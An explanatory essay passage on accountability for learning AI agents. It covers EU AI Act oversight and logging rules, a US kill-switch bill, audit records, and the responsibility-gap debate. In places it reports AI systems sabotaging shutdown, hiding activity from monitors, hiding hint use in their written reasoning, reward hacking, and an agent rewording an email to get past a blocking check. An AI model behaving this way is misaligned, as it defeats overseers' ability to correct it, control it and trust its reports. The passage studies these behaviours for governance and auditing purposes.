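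Rollback needs similar preparation. If the agent learns in use, the deployer has to know when the trouble began so that they can pick the right saved version. If the agent has memory, the deployer has to restore its notes and records too. The deployer can at best make amends for acts outside the system, for instance by refunding a mistaken charge or apologising for an email. Investigators may need the faulty version, so it makes sense to copy it before replacing it.

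### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers, who are roughly the developers, to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 also requires the provider to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

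This list covers most of the controls that work during or after an act, and it sensibly requires more than a stop button. But it does not specify how quickly a person must be able to react or what share of the system's actions someone must review. The power to reverse an output also helps little once the system has acted on it, for example when a lift has already left. How strict the duty is will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

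It may not cover the tower's controller. Lifts are on the Act's list of products, but AI in a listed product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the product needs an independent safety assessment. A program that only decides which lift answers a call is probably not a safety component in the ordinary sense. But the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health, and the patient's lawyers could argue that this program's failure did.

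These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). If the tower's controller is covered, the 2028 date would apply to it.

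### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the government order an interruption. It would apply only to systems far larger than any lift controller. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

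The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days from enactment to make rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the rules, it would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself and that DHS would get no direct access to its servers.

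DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases in which nobody has yet been harmed, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding what it does from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the provision on unintended goals could cover much of the reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation that researchers have reported, had it happened in use. However, the bill calls the pursuit of such goals a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives much graver examples.

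After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill does not give people who suffer harm a claim for compensation.

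The bill might not have covered the breach of Hugging Face that preceded it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the agents were no longer inside a structured test once they had broken into another company. The unreleased model looks like the greater obstacle, because the bill covers companies based on technology that they offer to others and earn money from. But DHS would have to update these definitions every year and might be able to widen them.

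Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. By 26 November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, a member will have to introduce it again.

Its prospects in the next Congress are better but uncertain. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties, but also notes that President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was still unclear what form the new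 majority's work on AI would take, and that the states might move faster.

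## Records that let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did

When an agent has harmed somebody, people outside the company that built it can find out what it did and why only if somebody arranged beforehand to keep the right records. Suppose the patient on floor 34 called a lift at 9:00 and it came at 9:30. At 9:14 a lift became free, but the controller sent it to the lobby. To explain that dispatch, an investigator needs most of the following.

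| Record | What it would contain for the 9:14 dispatch | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the calls, lift positions and loads that reached the controller | whether the controller had any sign that someone was waiting on floor 34 |
| Internal state | its estimated probability of a conference, or its stored notes | why the same observation led to a different dispatch the day before |
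| Action | the lift it chose, and where that lift then went | whether the controller chose badly or the lift failed to obey |
| Reward | the score that followed, broken down into its terms | whether the long wait scored well or badly |
| Policy version | the parameters in use at 9:14 | whether this was the controller that passed the tests |
| Random seed | the number that started its sequence of random choices | whether the dispatch was an experiment |
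| Permissions | the shields, limits and manual overrides in force | whether the controller could have sent the lift to floor 34 at all |
| Task setter | who set the reward weights or switched on a special mode, and when | whom to ask about the instructions |

The reward entry helps an investigator tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. The policy version is easy to lose. If the controller learns after every journey, the version that made the 9:14 dispatch may have existed for less than a minute.

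A computer usually generates random numbers from a formula, so starting again from the same seed reproduces the same sequence. If the controller explores, the 9:14 dispatch may have been one of its 50 daily experiments on passengers, and the investigator could then examine the human decision to allow them. The log should also record the probability with which the policy chose each action, for a reason explained below.

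### Replaying a run and explaining it

To replay the dispatch, the investigator loads the policy version from 9:14, gives it the recorded observation, internal state and seed, and checks whether it sends the lift to the lobby again. If it does something else, the record is incomplete or wrong. A language model may not repeat its output even with the same seed, because rounding differences can change which word it picks. An investigator would therefore run it many times and count how often it chooses the same action.

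An outsider may have no old version of the agent to load. Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers can change a trained model without changing its interface. The tower's owner could use the lift software all year without noticing that the developer had changed its controller.

A successful replay shows that the controller would send the lift to the lobby again, but not why. To find out, the investigator can change one input at a time and rerun the policy. If the controller picks floor 34 once there are fewer calls from the lobby, it chose the lobby because of those calls. If lengthening the patient's wait never changes the choice, the controller was not using the length of the wait, perhaps because its observations did not include that information.

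### What another policy would have done

The patient's lawyers may also want to know whether a better controller would have brought the lift in time. They can easily find out what another policy would have done at 9:14 by giving it the recorded observation. If it would have sent the lift up instead of down, the record is of little direct use after that, because different people would have boarded and the observation at 9:15 would have been different.

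One remedy is a model of the environment, such as the Amsterdam simulation, which replays recorded button presses so that any policy can be run on them. Such a model depends on assumptions about people, for instance that nobody gives up and takes the stairs, and each side in a lawsuit could build a simulator that favours it. A reasonable first check is to run the policy that was actually in use. If the simulator does not reproduce the half-hour wait, its results for another policy deserve little weight.

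The other remedy is to use past data from the real building, provided that the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. Gilbert and colleagues describe such offline methods as reweighting historical data to estimate the effects of a new policy. In the simplest version, the estimated return of a new policy π′ from n recorded runs of the old policy π is

$$\hat{J}(\pi') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

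G<sub>i</sub> is the return of run i, and h<sub>t</sub> is all the information available to the policy at step t. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is larger for runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The log should contain the probabilities in the denominator.

Suppose in one situation the old policy sends the lift to the lobby 99% of the time and to floor 34 the other 1%, while the new policy always sends it to floor 34. Each record of a lift going to floor 34 then gets a weight of 100, and all other records get zero. Of 10,000 records of that situation, about 100 are useful, which is enough for a rough estimate.

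But the patient waited through about 54 decisions. If the two policies differ in this way at only three of them, one run in a million matches the new policy. At 5,000 dispatches a day, the tower would need about thirty years to produce a million runs of 54 decisions. If the old policy never sent the lift to floor 34, the formula divides by zero and the data cannot be used to evaluate the new policy. This might happen with a frozen controller that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Exploration puts passengers at some risk, but it also produces the evidence needed to judge an alternative policy.

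### The agent's own account

A language-model agent's explanation of why it did something is more output from the same model. It is usually fluent, but it may not describe the computation that led to the act.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and omitted the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39 percent.

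Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where following a wrong hint earned reward. It learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated therapy experiments, where the model's reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the patient.

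A log is better evidence than the agent's own account because separate software writes it, and training does not reward that software for making the act look good. Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting is also worth keeping because it may reveal a plan and predates any complaint. An investigator can treat it as a claim to test. If a language model running the lifts wrote that it chose the lobby because the lobby was crowded, the investigator can rerun the decision with an empty lobby and see whether the choice changes.

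### Five conditions for an audit

Records also have to last until someone needs them, and an outsider has to be able to trust them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a language-model agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. These conditions also suit a lift controller.

Action recoverability means that every relevant action appears in the record with enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues use separate measures for the share of actions recorded and the share of necessary details that survive. A tower log could include all 5,000 of a day's dispatches but be nearly useless for reconstructing them if it gave only the time of each one.

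Lifecycle coverage concerns the context of an action, such as retries and approvals. In one example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses something it should not. The log shows both actions but omits that a check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the log cannot tell whether the agent was getting around the check.

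Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent kept to a rule. The auditor may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record does not settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry contains, the record never settles the matter, however many events it includes. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it has practical consequences. If the tower's log leaves out when each call began, and nothing else in it reveals the time, nobody can check a rule that no call may wait longer than 300 seconds.

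Responsibility attribution requires a chain from the action back to the person who started it, through any tools, other agents and approvals in between.

The remaining condition, evidence integrity, concerns tampering, which Nian and colleagues grade in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system lets people add entries but not change existing ones. At the third, each entry also includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. At the highest, the system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the original system. Even a signed log can preserve a wrong reading from a faulty door sensor, and a signature added after the accident doesn't show whether someone altered the log before it was signed.

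### How far current agents meet them

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves. They first ran a security scanner over six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

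The paper uses these security weaknesses as indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit. A system that accepts unchecked commands may well keep poor records, but the scan did not measure the records. The 617 findings are also not confirmed faults, and many may be false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence class. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it automatically classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those 615 reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the rate may not carry over to the six projects.

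There is stronger evidence that good logging is practical. Aegis, a program that sits between a language model and its tools, checks each command before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The program also writes a signed, hash-linked record. In a test of 1,000 commands, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per command, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of them. Users would hardly notice this delay, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Commands held for human review would take much longer.

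Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of 500 harmless commands. At that rate, the tower's 5,000 daily dispatches would produce 60 false alarms a day. Aegis's records identify the program that carried out an action better than they identify the person or agent that started the chain of events leading to it.

The third set of results concerns what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The experiments used groups of four to six agents, so they apply only indirectly to a single agent. Each agent's choice of words carried a faint statistical signal that an auditor with the key could detect in the final text. The method assigned about 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent.

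When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's attribution score was between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for the alternatives. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, though the alternatives' very low scores suggest that the test was harder than picking one agent. In either case, the method's score is weak evidence for blaming anyone. The method also has to be in place before the text is written, and it cannot recover a missing observation or repair an altered record. It would not work for a lift controller that writes no text.

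Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used their five conditions to audit a real system from start to finish. They looked only at open-source projects, and companies may keep better records internally. They also give no guidance on how complete a record has to be. They make a good case that it is feasible for developers to keep detailed records, but a weaker one about how bad present records are.

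### Reward Reports

A perfect log of dispatches would still not explain why the developer rewarded a low average wait. Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, record that kind of decision. Each report has six parts:

- System details give the organisation responsible, a contact and the dates on which the reward was in use.
- Optimisation intent covers the goal, the measures that enter the reward, the measures that people monitor outside it, and known ways in which similar systems have gone wrong.
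- Institutional interface lists the people and bodies affected, and says how they can contest a decision.
- Implementation describes the reward, the observations, the learning algorithm and the flow of data, including how often the developer retrains the system.
- Evaluation reports the tests and how far they can predict behaviour in use.
- System maintenance sets dates for reviewing the report and events that trigger an earlier review, and contains the change log.

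In the change log, the developer records when it changed the system, what prompted the change and what it learned. For the tower, an entry might record that on 3 March the developer replaced the mean wait with the mean squared wait after complaints from floor 34. A trigger might be any wait over ten minutes. Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to write down the rewards and observations they considered and rejected. They call the reports "design receipts" that people harmed by a system could use in litigation. For example, the patient's lawyers could use a record that the developer had considered measuring each caller's wait but left it out to save money.

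Developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model's recommended uses, test results and known problems. A model card suits a frozen agent fairly well, but a changing system may no longer use the policy its card describes. A new card for each version would not be enough, as Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2023, because a card does not record why the developer chose a learning method or what evidence would show that choice to be wrong. For example, a series of cards could show that the tower's controller got faster every month but omit that tenants had started taking the stairs.

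The sample reports in the 2023 paper include one on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, written with help from the chatbot's designers. Preparing it raised questions that the published model cards had not answered, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and what output would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline.

Reward Reports have weaknesses as evidence. The developer writes them and has reason to leave out embarrassing alternatives, particularly once lawyers expect to read them. They are also slow to write. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor said it could, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. Software would have to write most of the entries, with people explaining only the changes to the reward or the learning method. A report also describes only the design, so the investigator still needs the log to find out what happened at 9:14.

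### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets these purposes but, for most systems, doesn't list what the logs must contain. It does so only for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Their logs must give the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Only the last two match entries in the table above, covering part of the observation and some of the people involved. For a lift controller, Article 12 names none of the eight records, although a regulator could argue that nobody can identify a risk without the observation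 and the action.

It is unclear whether the log must include the policy version. A log must help to identify a substantial modification, but the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original safety assessment. A provider who had planned for the controller to learn from passengers could argue that the controller's daily changes don't count. Monitoring after sale might still require a record of them, since it is hard to monitor a product without knowing which version was running.

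Engineers may read more into the article than it says. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* page recommends logging each output with its context, giving every dataset an identifier, and keeping a run number that would let someone reconstruct how a model was made. That covers several entries in the table. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. In the tower, this would mean recording whether the caretaker saw the alarm and thought someone else was handling it.

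Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs the party controls, so the tower's owner may have nothing to keep if the manufacturer stores everything on its servers. Six months is also short for a patient whose lasting injury takes time to become clear. But Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities immediately when they identify a serious incident, which should at least alert people to save the logs.

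None of these duties applies yet, and they may never apply to the tower's controller. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, provides that AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, is not a safety component. A program that shortens waits seems to fit that description, but the next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the patient's lawyers still have much the same argument as before. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well, and lifts may be among them.

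### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Detailed logs can reveal private information. If floor 34 housed a clinic, a record of every journey might show who went there and how often. The log can leave out names, since the controller works without them, but a regular journey at an unusual hour may still identify someone. The owner can restrict access and, unless an incident has occurred, delete old records. Protecting privacy is harder with a language-model agent, because its history may contain whole emails and medical documents.

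Removing private details from a record can also remove the evidence that would settle a case. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but acknowledge that they have not shown which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. Encrypting the sensitive details and giving the key to someone other than the owner seems better than deleting them immediately, though data protection law may not always allow this.

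The cost of storage is a weaker objection for a system like the lifts. An observation of 28 numbers, with the action, reward and other short entries, takes perhaps 200 bytes, so 5,000 dispatches a day come to about a megabyte. Saving the policy takes more space if it keeps changing. A network with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so saving a copy after every dispatch would fill 20 gigabytes a day. The developer could instead save one copy each night and recompute the versions in between from the day's log and seeds. Large language models are far bigger, but where many users share one version, the developer has to store it only once.

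An investigator can replay a dispatch without publishing the developer's parameters and reward weights, which the developer may claim are trade secrets. An independent expert could examine the controller under a duty of confidentiality, which a court may be able to impose when it orders disclosure, or the developer could run the replay while the expert watched. In the second case, the expert would need to confirm that the developer had loaded the right version. If the developer had deposited a hash of each version with an outside body on the day of its release, the expert could compare that hash with one computed from the version in the replay. A mismatch would expose a developer who had substituted a controller that performed better. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the parameters.

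## Whether learning machines leave harms for which nobody is responsible

A complete record of the 9:14 dispatch could show which policy sent the lift to the lobby, and why. It could also show that everyone who built, tested and ran the controller had acted reasonably, which might leave the patient with nobody to blame. Matthias named this situation the responsibility gap in 2004, and philosophers have disagreed since about whether it exists.

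### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual, whether written or just understood, sets out what a device will do, and a person who uses the device accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, since no manual can list what it will do next year. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

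1. A person is justly responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Some of the things such a machine does will cause harm.
4. So there are harms for which no person is justly responsible.

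Matthias argues that reinforcement learning can leave harms for which nobody is responsible. In his view, the agent keeps learning while in use, so nobody can finish checking its policy before release. Mistakes are also an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error, so the agent's creator has to permit them. He thinks this gap in responsibility will not go away because society can't do without such machines, since simple fixed programs could not run sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower.

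Matthias's argument, as he states it, does not cover a frozen controller. His claim that developers have to permit errors also partly undermines his argument, because they can decide which errors to permit, for example by limiting the controller's experiments on passengers.

According to *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), a person is to blame for failing in an obligation if they are a moral agent (roughly, someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them), they caused the harm, and they knew or should have known that what they did was wrong or would have unacceptable results. Under the knowledge condition, not knowing that a mean-wait reward could strand people is a poor excuse for a developer who never worked out what the reward allows.

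Whether learning removes control depends on what control means. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand report Ezio di Nucci's point that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. The tower's owner installs a learning controller to reduce waiting times across the building, and in exchange gives up the choice of each dispatch. Matthias is right that nobody controlled the dispatch at 9:14, but somebody may still have controlled enough of what led to it to be responsible for it.

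### Three replies and the answers to them

People still control whether a machine is released and the limits within which it acts. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a person who lacks control at the moment of a harm can be indirectly to blame for it, as when someone is drunk at the time of an accident but could have prevented it while still sober.

Matthias partly anticipated this, conceding in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he distinguishes that from responsibility for what a lift then does, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, likewise distinguish responsibility for handing over control from direct responsibility for the choices the system makes afterwards.

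This answer has some force, because the drunk person had already been careless while sober, whereas releasing a well-tested controller need not be careless. We can therefore blame someone by tracing the harm back to the release only if something was wrong with the release. Something was wrong in the case of the mean-wait reward, but perhaps not in the case where the training data looked complete to a careful engineer.

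A related reply is that, to be responsible, people need only foresee the kind of harm, not the particular event. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then kills civilians. They argue that the commander, given enough knowledge and training, is culpable for the decision to use it. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

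Matthias answers that a statistical fact is no guarantee. A manufacturer who knows that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance still does not know which lift will fail, or when. But people are often responsible for harms they could predict only statistically. The organiser of a firework display who knows that one rocket in a thousand goes astray is to blame for letting the crowd stand too close, even without knowing which rocket it will be. Defenders of the gap could better answer that "some harm or other" is always foreseeable, so foreseeability would make people responsible for too much unless the kind of harm is specific enough to guard against. An excessive wait for someone on an upper floor is specific enough. Negligence law has its own test of foreseeability, which need not match the moral one.

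Somebody could also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could sign what they called a blank cheque, taking responsibility for whatever a military robot did as part of the burden of holding office. *Responsibility Before Freedom* offers a version for users. It argues that nobody should have the freedom to act unless they can recognise the same right in others and face blame for violating it. A machine cannot do this, so its user lends it their own right to act.

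Matthias would call it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control, and signing an acceptance of responsibility does not give them control. The tower's owner could promise beforehand to answer for every wait and pay for the consequences. That would be useful to the patient, but it would not show that the owner had done anything wrong. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore a better basis for explanations and compensation than for blame. It could also create a scapegoat if a company gave the responsibility to a junior employee who had no power to change the controller.

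### A gap or an accident

Even without learning machines, some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a twenty-minute delay and poor visibility in a sandstorm. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Those who argue that learning machines create a responsibility gap have to explain how it differs from an accident like this.

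Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human is to blame. They argue that no machine has yet produced one. If everybody took proper care, the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting. If somebody did not, that person is at least indirectly to blame.

Johannes Himmelreich's definition makes gaps easier to find. As Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) quote it, a gap occurs when an agent that cannot itself be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been. Most people would blame a human attendant who ignored floor 34 for half an hour. If a controller did the same after careful design and testing, that would be a gap for Himmelreich and an accident for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. Much of this disagreement is about words,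 but either way the patient has nobody to be angry with, as they would have had with an attendant.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. He owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, whether or not they were at fault. For a driverless lorry, these people might include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

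Kiener presents this as the best explanation of the lorry case rather than as a proof, and acknowledges that the philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. The view also replaces blame with a milder duty to explain. But it meets part of Matthias's challenge, because Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves or if others may rightly resent or praise them. On Kiener's view, many people owe the patient an explanation, though perhaps there is nobody whom the patient may resent.

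Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the risk to each person was as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller seem to leave engineers to decide the hard question of what counts as reasonable care for a learning system. Deciding how long a wait on floor 34 is tolerable, for example, is not a purely technical matter.

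Munch and colleagues go further and argue that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, even if nobody ever finds out. If officials and a program would make equally many mistakes in deciding who receives benefits, using the program spares some officials from becoming wrongdoers. Munch and colleagues do not claim that this reason usually outweighs others. It looks weak beside the interests of people who wrongly lose their benefits and want someone to correct the mistake. Peter Königs has also argued that gaps need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply is about the meaning of the words and does not show how much harm a gap does.

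The machine itself might fill the gap. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that reinforcement-learning agents acquire abilities through practice and feedback, somewhat as people acquire skills. If future agents could understand reasons, explain what they did and learn from criticism, they would count as responsible in a basic sense, though not yet in a moral one. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether any agent will develop these abilities, and a lift controller that compares 41 estimates is far from having them.

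### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, which much of this dispute treats as one. They argue that AI can weaken each kind, even if the system does not learn.

In a culpability gap, which is close to what Matthias had in mind, people contribute to an avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse. Large organisations produced such cases long before AI did, an effect known as the problem of many hands. A self-driving car adds more contributors, since its behaviour may depend on a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, a regulator and data from thousands of other drivers. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to take care, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation.

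A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because an opaque system produced it. In the tower, the caretaker could apologise to the patient but could not explain why no lift had come.

A public accountability gap is the same sort of failure in public bodies, which must justify their decisions to citizens. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from officials, who used to meet applicants, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public rarely sees. The tower would have this problem if it were a public hospital whose managers could not explain how its lifts prioritise calls.

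The gap in active responsibility exists when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy and well-being are not her concern. An engineer who regards waiting time as a purely technical quantity might think similarly about floor 34.

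Separating the four is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An explanation of the controller's choice might help the caretaker answer the patient, but an explanation given only afterwards would not have helped anyone prevent the wait. New liability rules might get the patient compensated, but they would not apply to a developer whose equally careless design had so far harmed nobody.

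### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for meaningful human control, an idea that came from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, which sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. Nobody needs to program these reasons into the machine, because a person in the arrangement can respond to them. A lift controller that serves the lobby while somebody on floor 34 needs help does not track the owner's reason for having lifts. But if a caretaker notices and sends a lift up in time, the arrangement as a whole may still track it.

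The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. Suppose the caretaker hears every complaint from floor 34 but cannot change the controller, while the developer could change it but never hears the complaints. This arrangement fails the condition because neither person meets all the requirements alone, even though the two meet them together.

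In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The criminal case focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this focus is too narrow. Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Tracking requires considering both the company and the authorities, since the car's behaviour reflected their plans. Tracing requires asking whether anyone had prepared the operator to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

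The conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging a case afterwards. They depend heavily on the words "relevant" and "sufficient", and the people involved may have conflicting reasons, as when the passengers in the lobby also want a lift. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their proposal as a sketch that needs further work. They also doubt that it suits every learning system, because people may no longer be able to show that a system that can reprogram itself is tracking anybody's reasons.

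Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reach a similar practical conclusion, although they deny that there are responsibility gaps. They worry instead about control gaps, in which an agent has causal control without the moral control that the situation calls for. They suggest closing such gaps through meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control or making the agent a moral agent. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) would replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. For the tower, this would usefully separate cases where nobody can find out who was responsible, which better records could fix, from cases where nobody was in a position to restrain the controller.

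### Two faults that would each have been enough

Most of these accounts depend on people being able to tell who or what caused the harm. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, an English case from the 1960s, a casualty doctor sent away a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man would have died even with proper treatment, so the failure to treat him did not cause his death. Likewise, the patient on floor 34 has no case over the lift's delay if a prompt lift would have made no difference.

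The but-for test fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the controller decides how urgent a call is by multiplying the wait that a sensor reports by the weight that the reward gives to long waits. The developer has set the weight at zero, and the sensor for floor 34 is stuck at zero. Correcting only one fault would leave the product at zero, so neither fault passes the test, and it seems that nothing caused the wait.

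The UK Supreme Court recognised this problem in a 2021 insurance case, Financial Conduct Authority v Arch. It gave the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them contributed to the fall.

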